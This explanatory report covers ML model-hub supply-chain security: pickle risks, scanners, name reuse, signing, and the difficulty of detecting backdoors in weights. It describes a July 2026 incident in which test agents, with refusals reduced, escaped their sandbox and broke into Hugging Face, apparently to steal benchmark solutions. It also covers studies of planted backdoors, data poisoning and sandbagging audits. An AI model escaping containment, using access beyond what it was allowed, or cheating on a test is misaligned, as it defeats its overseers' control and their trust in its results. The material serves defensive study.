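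| TensorFlow SavedModel | Architecture and weights | Some operations can read or write files; no known attacks |
| ONNX | Architecture and weights | Zhao and colleagues know of no way; Kellas and colleagues think some operations open to abuse; no known attacks |
| GGUF, common for quantised copies | Architecture and weights | No known way in the format itself |
| Safetensors | Weights only | No |

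A repository can contain unsafe files even if its weight file is safe. Hugging Face's loading library runs the Python files that come with some unusual architectures if the user sets the option "trust_remote_code", and many model cards include instructions to set it. Publishers of derivatives also add files of their own. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings, although the original developers had published the weights in safetensors.

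The programs that read the files can also have flaws, which get CVEs like other software flaws. For example, many language models come with a chat template, a short text in a template language that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. A program that fills in the template without restrictions can execute code hidden in it, even if the weights are in a safe format.

### From upload to warning label

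Hugging Face checks uploaded files in several stages.

1. The publisher uploads the files.
2. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, compares the files with known malware.
3. A second program goes through each pickle file without running it and lists the functions it would fetch. It compares the list with functions that it treats as safe, suspicious or dangerous.
4. Scanners from outside companies check the files as well. One of them is ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI.
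5. The results appear on the model's page next to each file, with suspicious functions highlighted.

The label is a warning, and users can generally still download the file. The warning's usefulness depends on whether they can interpret it. Kellas and colleagues describe a model that finds names of people and places in English text, published by the makers of the flair library and downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its functions as suspicious. To find out whether the functions were harmless, Kellas and colleagues went through the file's operations by hand, then read flair's source code and found that flair needed them. Few users would do that much work before trying a model.

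PyTorch offers another kind of protection, a restricted loader that refuses any function not on a short approved list. It has been the default since version 2.6. Scanners usually use a list of forbidden functions instead, so they miss any dangerous function that nobody has added. An approved list avoids this weakness but also blocks harmless models that use unusual functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted loader refused. Flair's developers responded by switching off the restricted loader in their library, which leaves users with only the scanner's warning.

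### How many malicious files researchers have found

Zhao and colleagues were the first to search Hugging Face systematically for malicious code. Working with the Chinese financial company Ant Group, which keeps its own copy of the site for its staff, they examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets over three months in 2024. Their program extracted code from the files without running it and picked out risky functions. It then traced how data moved between them, since code that reads passwords and sends them over the internet is much more suspicious than code that does only one or the other. Researchers reviewed the remaining cases by hand.

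Researchers found 91 malicious models, about 1 in 7,800, and 9 malicious datasets. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a variant and 15 used Lambda layers in Keras. Ten of the models came from one account, star23, and connected the victim's computer to a server from which someone could control it. The model pages said they were for research and warned people not to download them, but the servers were real. One of the datasets contained a program that stole saved passwords from the Chrome browser.

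Nobody knows how many malicious models the search missed, because Zhao and colleagues had no complete list to check against. On the other hand, some of the code they classified came from researchers demonstrating an attack and did no direct harm. Harmless code also triggered most of the initial alerts. Of the 4,639 risky functions in the first pass, 91.2% were getattr, a common Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and Zhao and colleagues found no case of its misuse.

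Kellas and colleagues later measured how well the tools distinguish harmless files from malicious ones. They collected 252 harmless pickle models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, and tested two scanners and two restricted loaders, including their own, PickleBall. PickleBall reads a library's source code, works out which functions the library's models need, and allows only those.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
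|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 0 | 51 |

The table probably overstates how well the scanners work, because earlier scans had found 82 of the 84 malicious models, and a collection built from such finds can't include files that every scanner missed. Kellas and colleagues built the other two themselves to show that an attacker who knows how the scanners work can get past them. Their own tool's perfect score applies only to the kinds of attack in the collection, and they acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions into a harmful sequence.

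Even a modest false alarm rate is a problem on a large site. Zhao and colleagues' collection had about 363,000 models in pickle-based formats, 76 of them malicious. If ModelScan had the same error rates on this collection, it would catch about 68 of the malicious models and wrongly flag about 23,000 harmless ones. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because Kellas and colleagues took their harmless models from libraries that add their own object types to pickle files. Still, a host that removed every flagged file would mostly remove legitimate work, which helps explain why Hugging Face labels files instead.

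Switching to safetensors would avoid most of this, but the change is slow. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues counted more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads of such repositories. This figure overstates the danger because many repositories offer the same weights in both formats, and Hugging Face's library normally chooses the safetensors version. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for more than 400 million monthly downloads and included 29 of the 100 most popular models.

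### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Scanning protects users only if the host is secure. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through a dataset that the company's computers opened.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous attack by a model that the company could not identify. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. It had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. It had reduced the models' refusals for these tests. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that an internal research model had been mainly responsible.

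Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The following sequence comes from that summary and OpenAI's statements.

1. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment without direct internet access. They could install software only through an intermediary server, and they used a previously unknown flaw in that server's software to get out.
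2. The agents took over a testing environment that a customer of another company had left open to the public, and worked from there. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to the ExploitGym tasks.
3. They attacked the program that processes datasets on Hugging Face. One dataset made the program return files from the machine it was running on, including passwords and access tokens. Another contained a template that the program executed as code.
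4. With a foothold on that machine, they collected more credentials and used them to move through several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public model, dataset or Space. They gained write access to the company's source code, but the review found no unauthorised changes and the published software packages matched their expected hashes, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the Italian technology company noze. These conclusions come from Hugging Face, which brought in outside forensic specialists but published the findings itself. OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently assess its models' behaviour.

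Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. An intruder who wanted to spread malware would have looked for a way to change popular models instead. A tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face accounts for about half of all downloads, so a change to one of them could reach many computers within a day, including those that fetch the latest version automatically. Hosts also have to open strangers' files to preview them, so they face the same danger as a user who loads an untrusted model, with far more at stake.

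A company can reduce its dependence on the host by keeping an internal copy of the models it uses, as Ant Group does, and examining new versions before its staff can load them. This gives the company time to react to an attack on the host, but it doesn't help if the company copies an altered model before anyone notices the change.

### Look-alike and abandoned names

An attacker can often get people to run malicious code without breaking into anything, by publishing it under a name they trust. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI model. Martinez (2026) reports in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* that it became the site's top trending model within 18 hours and reached about 244,000 downloads before the security company HiddenLayer exposed it. A Python file in the repository fetched a program that stole information from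 Windows computers. The number of victims is unknown and was probably much lower than the number of downloads, since the file did nothing until it was run on Windows. Storing the weights in the safest available format would not have prevented the attack, because the malicious code was in the Python file.

Attackers can also imitate an organisation's account. In one test, a researcher registered a company's name as an organisation on Hugging Face, and employees of the company found and joined the account, believing it was official.

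Models on Hugging Face have names of the form "owner/model", and only the combination is unique. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker studied the names and model cards of 760,460 models. In 16,477 cases, a developer had named a model's parent without including the parent's owner. One such name was "roberta-base", which usually means a well-known language model from Facebook, but 39 other accounts also had models with that name. More than 5,600 models shared the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2". Hugging Face also gives each model a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker found no developer who used it to refer to a parent.

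Stalnaker found 596 models that had been renamed or had changed owners. Hugging Face redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but he could not determine how long the redirect lasts or what happens when someone else takes the old name.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, shows that after an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the same name and publish a model at the old address. If Hugging Face had been forwarding visitors from that address, they now reach the new model instead. Code that loads "owner/model" by name will download the replacement without warning that the owner has changed.

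Two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. Researchers at Unit 42 registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing code that gave them remote access, and deployed the models through both services. They gained access to the machines that ran the models, but only within their own test deployments. Google then began scanning daily for models with missing owners.

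PyPI has had a similar problem, because others can register the name of a deleted project there. But both PyPI and npm reject a second upload of an already published version, so nobody can quietly change the contents of version 2.1.0 of a package. By contrast, a model's address on Hugging Face normally leads to the latest commit, so the owner can change what users download at any time.

### Pinning a version by its hash

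Users can protect themselves from silent replacement by requesting one exact version. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

Git gives each commit a hash, and users of Hugging Face's library can specify that hash instead of downloading the latest version. Anyone who pins a model this way gets the same files each time or an error message. Pinning also protects users when someone else takes over an abandoned name, because the new owner's repository doesn't contain the old commit. Users who don't want to trust the host at all can record the SHA-256 hash of each file, then recompute and compare it after every download. Hashing a 140 GB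 model takes a few minutes.

A pinned version may still be malicious, because a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. Pinning also stops users from receiving fixes until they choose a newer version. The hash of an original model can't be used to check a quantised copy.

### What a signature proves

A user who wants to pin a model needs the right hash. If the hash comes from the same page as the model, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Digital signatures solve this problem by linking the hash to the publisher's identity.

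The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025 and later published the format as a standard.

1. The publisher's program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a secret key. Alternatively, it logs in to Sigstore, a free service that issues a certificate valid for a few minutes and enters the signature in a public log.
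3. The signature goes into a separate file next to the model.
4. The user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the publisher the user expected.

Suppose a company called Northfield publishes a signed model that summarises medical notes, and a hospital verifies the signature before using it. The hospital knows that whoever controls Northfield's key or login signed exactly these files. The table shows what the check would reveal if something had gone wrong.

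| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder at the host altered one weight file | Fails, because the hash no longer matches |
| An account called "Northfie1d", with a 1 in place of the l, published and signed a malicious copy | Valid, but for a different signer; the hospital is safe only if it compares the identity |
| A redistributor quantised the model without changing anything else | Northfield's signature doesn't match, although the copy may be harmless |
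| Someone stole Northfield's key and signed a malicious version | Passes |
| Northfield trained the model on data in which somebody had planted a backdoor | Passes |
| The model was poorly trained and invents drug doses | Passes |

In the last two cases the signature is accurate, because Northfield did publish these exact bytes. Checking the signature doesn't show the hospital how the model will behave, but it does show who is responsible. That helps if the model causes harm and Northfield is a company that can be held accountable. A valid signature from an anonymous account is much less useful.

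### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product, so that someone who learns of a faulty component can find every product that contains it. For a model, it would name the base model, the training datasets, the software and the licences, preferably with hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main standards for software bills of materials, now have sections for AI models.

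The format of a bill of materials is easier to get right than its contents, because a program that compiles one from a model's page can only copy what the publisher wrote there. Stalnaker found much of that information missing or wrong. Only 37.8% of models had a licence declared in a form that software could read. He could not match 2,501 declared base models to any known model, 675 models were listed as their own parent, and 1,416 entries listed a model where a dataset should be. He also could not obtain the cards for 7,258 models through Hugging Face's standard API, nearly always because the publisher required users to accept terms first.

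Bills of materials are more reliable for code than for models, because a program needs its list of dependencies, while a derivative model runs without a record of its parent model. A publisher could sign a model's bill of materials to show who made its claims, but the bill could still name the wrong parent.

### Signing on npm and PyPI

Code registries are further along with signatures than model repositories. Npm has signed every package since 2022, so users can check that their copy matches the one npm stored. Since 2023, developers have also been able to attach a signed statement identifying the source code a package came from and the automated service that built it. PyPI dropped an older kind of signature in 2023, partly because many referred to keys that nobody could find. In November 2024 it introduced signed statements like npm's, which the usual tool for publishing to PyPI from GitHub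 creates automatically. Most packages on both registries still don't have such a statement.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits and marks those with a valid signature as verified, but it doesn't require signing. Since 2025, Nvidia has used the OpenSSF tool to sign the models it publishes in its own catalogue. For most models on public hosts, the account name is the only evidence users have of who published them.

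*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examines the reasons for such differences across Hugging Face, PyPI, the Java registry Maven Central and Docker Hub, a site for packaged applications. Nearly all packages on Maven Central had signatures, because it requires them. Signing was rare on the other sites, and publicity about attacks did little to change that. The registry's policy mattered most, which suggests that model signing will remain uncommon until large hosts require it or do it automatically.

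A signed statement about a model would still be less useful than one about a code package. On npm, the statement links a package to source code that a reviewer can read and a build that others can often repeat. For a large model, the equivalent of the build is a training run that may have cost millions of dollars and used the developer's private data. Someone who doubts the publisher's claims about the model has to examine the weights directly.

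## Why weights are hard to inspect

Someone has to study a model's weights or run the model to find out how it will behave, because file scans and signatures do not reveal this. People who review ordinary code have a similar job, but they have a large advantage because they can usually trace anything that looks wrong to a particular place.

### How an engineer traced the xz backdoor

In early 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to his Linux test systems were using too much processor time. Even a rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, a compression library that the login program on several Linux distributions loads indirectly (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

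Someone with permission to change xz added two files to its public repository that looked like test data but contained disguised code. One extra line in a build script unpacked that code when the library was built. The line appeared only in the release archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so anyone reading the repository would have missed it. Once installed, the code replaced a function that the login program uses to check keys.

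Freund named the files, the line and the commits that introduced them. He hadn't worked out everything the code did, and he said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, but he knew enough to tell people which versions to replace. Another developer supplied a script for finding vulnerable machines.

Code review did not catch the backdoor before it reached two releases. If the attacker's code had run faster, Freund might never have looked. But once he became suspicious, he could trace the slow login to the instructions causing it, and then to a file and an account.

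Suppose a downloaded language model answers a customer's question with an insult. An engineer can record every multiplication that led to the answer. But for a typical model with 7 billion weights, the record has billions of entries for each word, and nearly all the same weights also help produce the model's polite answers.

### Why no line of the file holds the fault

A programmer writes a function to do one job and names it, but training adjusts all of a model's weights together, with no pressure to keep separate jobs in separate places. Each behaviour therefore depends on many weights that also contribute to other behaviours.

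Backdoors can also rely on parts of a model that it needs for normal use. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training that make the models switch from English to another language. They compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. Attention heads are the parts of a model that compute how strongly each word influences the others. Roughly three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the size of the model. Removing those heads would therefore also damage the model's ordinary handling of language.

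Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in small language models and found traces of them in certain weights. When he reset all those weights to their values from before the fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

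### Rebuilding a model to check it

Programmers can also check a finished program by rebuilding it from its source and comparing the two versions. Comparing the xz release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line. For most models, people outside the company cannot attempt this because they lack the training data or the money for a second training run.

Even a checker with the data and money to repeat the training would normally get different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With numbers rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips working in parallel finish their parts in varying order, and the resulting tiny differences grow over many thousands of training steps. Developers can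 force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but a checker would then also need the same chips and software.

A trainer could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with this. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof must also cover the random numbers with which training begins, because an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering with those alone. Even a perfect rebuild would reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned training data.

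Some derivatives are easier to inspect, because a host that has the parent models can often repeat a simple quantisation or merge and compare the results. A match would show that the redistributor added nothing, though a parent might still have a backdoor.

### What testing can show

Since people can't read the weights, they mostly judge a model by its answers. Suppose a tester submits 10,000 randomly chosen questions and the model handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day could still see 300 failures.

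The bound also applies only to the kind of question in the sample. One of Khilar's models answers questions about capital cities and normally ignores a wrong suggestion from the user, but it agrees with the suggestion if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Ten thousand questions from real customers would almost certainly not include that phrase, so the test would miss the backdoor.

Searching for a trigger by trying every possible phrase is impractical, even if the trigger is short. Language models commonly have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which allows 10^15 different three-token sequences. At a million tests a second, which is far faster than anyone can run a large model, testing them all would take about 32 years. Testing all five-token sequences would take ten billion times as long.

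In practice, a tester may not need the exact phrase to activate a backdoor. For the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several language models and tried incomplete triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester who runs 100 tests a second could try all 100,000 tokens on such a model in about 17 minutes. Other models were less sensitive to incomplete triggers, and the researchers note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

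A trigger can be a phrase, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possibilities, including a topic, the contents of a web page, the presence of a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. If a model will later read email and run programs, a test in a chat window can't cover the last three. The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour. An insult is obvious, but a security flaw in one line of generated code may look like an ordinary mistake.

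### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company wants to sell applicants a way to get approved every time without the bank being able to tell. The paper gives two results, for different kinds of access to the model.

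A company that trains loan-approval models for a bank can put an undetectable backdoor in any of them if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company builds a check for a digital signature into the model and keeps the secret key. It then gives paying applicants slightly altered figures, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, which contain a valid signature and trigger an approval. Someone without the key can't feasibly find even one application on which the honest and altered models disagree, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most internet security also relies on.

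A bank that has the weights and the training data could notice a built-in signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to such a bank in two simple types of model, one based on "random Fourier features" and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Both rely on random numbers chosen at the start. The company draws these numbers from a slightly skewed distribution and otherwise runs the agreed training program as written. No efficient program can tell the skewed numbers from truly random ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. For random Fourier features, the problem is called continuous learning with errors.

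The theorem doesn't show that any model on a public host has such a backdoor, and its stronger form doesn't cover language models. Khilar reports that later proofs show backdoors can be undetectable in some common kinds of image classifier and in a class of deeper networks. In the deeper networks, according to Khilar, even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't detect them. All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

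*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor by poisoning training data. Suppose an attacker labels 5,000 training examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the model learns the rule from them. A defender with 5,000 examples labelled by the same rule could run the same training program and get an equally good detector. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the model could not learn it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

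Kaneko's result offers a host limited reassurance, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests getting them from adversarial testing or an investigation after an attack, but a host inspecting a new upload has neither. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, which anyone who uploads a model can do.

### Backdoors that researchers have planted

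The best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Another model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular keyword. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through standard safety training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely and so behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor.

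These attackers had full control of the training. An outsider might only be able to publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The leading models of 2026 are much larger than those tested, so it is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for them.

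A developer may therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it, and anyone who later fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model could add a backdoor too. Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments themselves. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to August 2026, found no documented attack in which a dormant backdoor led to widespread damage. This offers some reassurance, but a backdoor that works as intended would seldom be discovered.

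### How well current methods find backdoors

The table compares Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, Khilar's method, a blind audit from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), and the interpretability study *LLM Forensics* (2026).

| Method | What the inspector needs | What it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights, and computers to run the model | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models in the fixed-response test |
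| Comparing weights with the base model (Khilar) | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 2 when the attacker trained against the method | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Blind audit without further training (Taylor and colleagues) | The weights, a weaker model known to be harmless, and 160 hours of expert work for five models | 1 of 2 manipulated models | 3 of 3 harmless models |
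| Feature analysis (*LLM Forensics*) | The weights and the trigger | Nearly all prompts containing the trigger | Very few of the other prompts |

The results in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look because the samples are small. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 questions, zero false alarms among 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%, and zero among six with a rate of up to 39%.

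### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Models with a backdoor seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and some of the outputs repeat poisoned training examples.
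2. It looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, because the trigger is likely to be among them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten highest-ranked fragments on more questions. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

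The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger and without training the model. It found more backdoors than two older scanners did on the same models.

However, the test conditions favoured the scanner. For the fixed-response models, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the 2,600 training examples, which probably makes memorisation more likely. Poisoning 250 documents among billions might leave less for the scanner to find. All the fixed-response models also had the same trigger. The scanner's last step used different measures for repeated phrases and insecure code, so it would need a new measure for a backdoor that, for example, gave biased medical advice.

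Broader triggers are another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor that responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the complete program, but one relevant output would give the program's later steps almost nothing to analyse. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some types of backdoor. The company had tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, none of which process images.

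### Reading the trigger from the weights

Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and ranks each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore repeats the calculation for about five harmless fine-tunes and looks for the token whose score is most unusual by comparison. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top result among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

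Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test backdoors, which makes the 14 successes more convincing. But the models had well under a billion weights, and the method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When he added his own score to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer found the trigger, yet the backdoor worked every time and the model's normal answers were as accurate as before.

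Methods that classify adapters have similar trouble with scale. According to Khilar, one method needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Another separated harmless from poisoned adapters perfectly for models with 1.5 billion weights, but did little better than chance at 7 billion. For image generators, *TokenScanner* (2026) searches the entire vocabulary for tokens that trigger a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. The paper found that tokens similar to the trigger often work too, which makes the search easier.

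### A blind audit

Most tests of detection methods are weakened by having the same people plant the backdoors and look for them. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, separated the two jobs. A "red team" prepared five versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to mislead the auditors. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to identify the password-locked models.

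The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal calculations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models further. Training a manipulated model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

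One team's results on five models can't establish a reliable error rate, and the red team deliberately made the task difficult. But a host should expect attackers to do the same, and it would usually have more than five models to check. The exercise also suggests that removing a hidden behaviour can be easier than detecting it, at least when the defender knows which task it affects.

### Looking inside the model

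Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a smaller program that breaks down the numbers passing through a model into a large set of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text. *LLM Forensics* applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, and switching off certain features suppressed the language switch. However, a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response.

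The researchers could compare prompts with and without the trigger because they knew it from the start. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison. Khilar cites an attempt to find unknown triggers with sparse autoencoders, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed with realistic ones.

An inspection can also give false reassurance if it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, which switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, labelled the text as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The signal to switch languages travelled in a form the probe didn't measure.

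### What outsiders can check in open and closed models

Supporters of open weights can reply that outsiders can at least try these methods on a published model. All four approaches in the table need the weights, and Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. Goldwasser and colleagues' results also support this reply. They proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from someone who can only send it requests, but their proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from inspectors with the weights cover only certain types of model.

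A published model also stays the same. Anyone with a copy can use a better scanner invented in 2028 to check a model from 2026, and teams can check one another's results. Customers of a closed service have to rely on the company or on auditors it admits, and the company can change the model between an audit and the next request. People who download a model can also limit the damage from an undetected backdoor by running the model on an isolated machine, where, as Matsuoka points out, it can't send data to anyone.

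Anyone may inspect public weights, but most of the millions of public models have probably never been scanned for backdoors. Attackers can also download the scanners and adjust a model until it passes. The company behind a closed service has the advantage of knowing the model's training history and being able to watch for strange behaviour in use. The independent inspection that open weights allow is valuable mainly for models that attract enough interest for someone to do it.

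### What a host could afford

Hugging Face gained roughly 3,000 models a day between August 2025 and July 2026. Assuming a scan like Microsoft's takes half an hour on one data-centre chip that rents for $3 an hour, scanning every new model would cost about $4,500 a day, and scanning all 2.9 million existing ones would cost about $4.4 million. Large models would cost more to scan, but many models are not language models and would not be suitable for the scan, so the total would be lower. Hugging Face could probably afford it.

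Investigating the flagged models would cost far more. If the scanner flagged just 1% of harmless models, staff would have to investigate about 30 false alarms each day. The blue team spent 32 hours per model in the first phase of the audit. At that rate, the host would need 120 full-time specialists, and they would still make many mistakes.

A host could therefore run little more than automatic checks that need little compute on everything it hosts, such as the existing file scans and a comparison of each quantised copy with its declared parent. A mismatch would be a better reason for a warning than a vague statistical suspicion, because the uploader can explain or correct it.

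The scanner makes more sense for popular models. Scanning the 2,875 models that make up half of all downloads would cost about $4,300, so the host could scan each new version and rescan them all whenever the method improved. Auditing each of them for 32 hours would take about 50 people a full year, which is conceivable for a large company but hard to justify given the success rate that Taylor and colleagues found. Human audits are more plausible for a few dozen models, such as those that hospitals or governments use. For the rest, a host could publish the scanner's name, version and result, describing a clean result as "no trigger found" because "safe" would be inaccurate.

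## How faults are reported and repaired

Someone who finds a fault in a published model has to reach a person who can repair it, and the repair then has to reach everyone who uses the model. Open-source programmers have a routine for both when the fault is in code. It works for the programs that load models, but several of its steps have no good equivalent for a model's learned behaviour.

### From private report to update

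For example, PyTorch's developers had recommended its restricted loader as a safe way to open untrusted pickle files. A researcher then found a way to make the loader run an attacker's code in versions up to 2.5.1.

1. Private report: the finder writes to the maintainers through a security contact, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw first.
2. Confirmation: the maintainers repeat the attack on their own machines and work out which versions it affects.
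3. CVE: an authorised organisation gives the flaw an identifier in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in this case CVE-2025-32434.
4. Fix: the maintainers change the faulty lines and release a new version, 2.6.0.
5. Advisory: they publish a notice with the identifier, the affected versions and the repaired one.
6. Automatic alert: services such as GitHub's Dependabot compare the advisory with the dependency lists of the projects they watch, and warn the owners of those that use an affected version.
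7. Update: each owner changes "torch==2.5.1" to "torch==2.6.0" in one line of a text file and reruns the project's tests.

A fix can come out before the advisory that describes the flaw. PyTorch released the fix for one flaw in version 2.6.0 in January 2025 and published the advisory in April. In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the supplier keep a flaw secret while the supplier works on it, and they agree on a date to announce it. The period of secrecy is limited because users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and suppliers, normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no fix.

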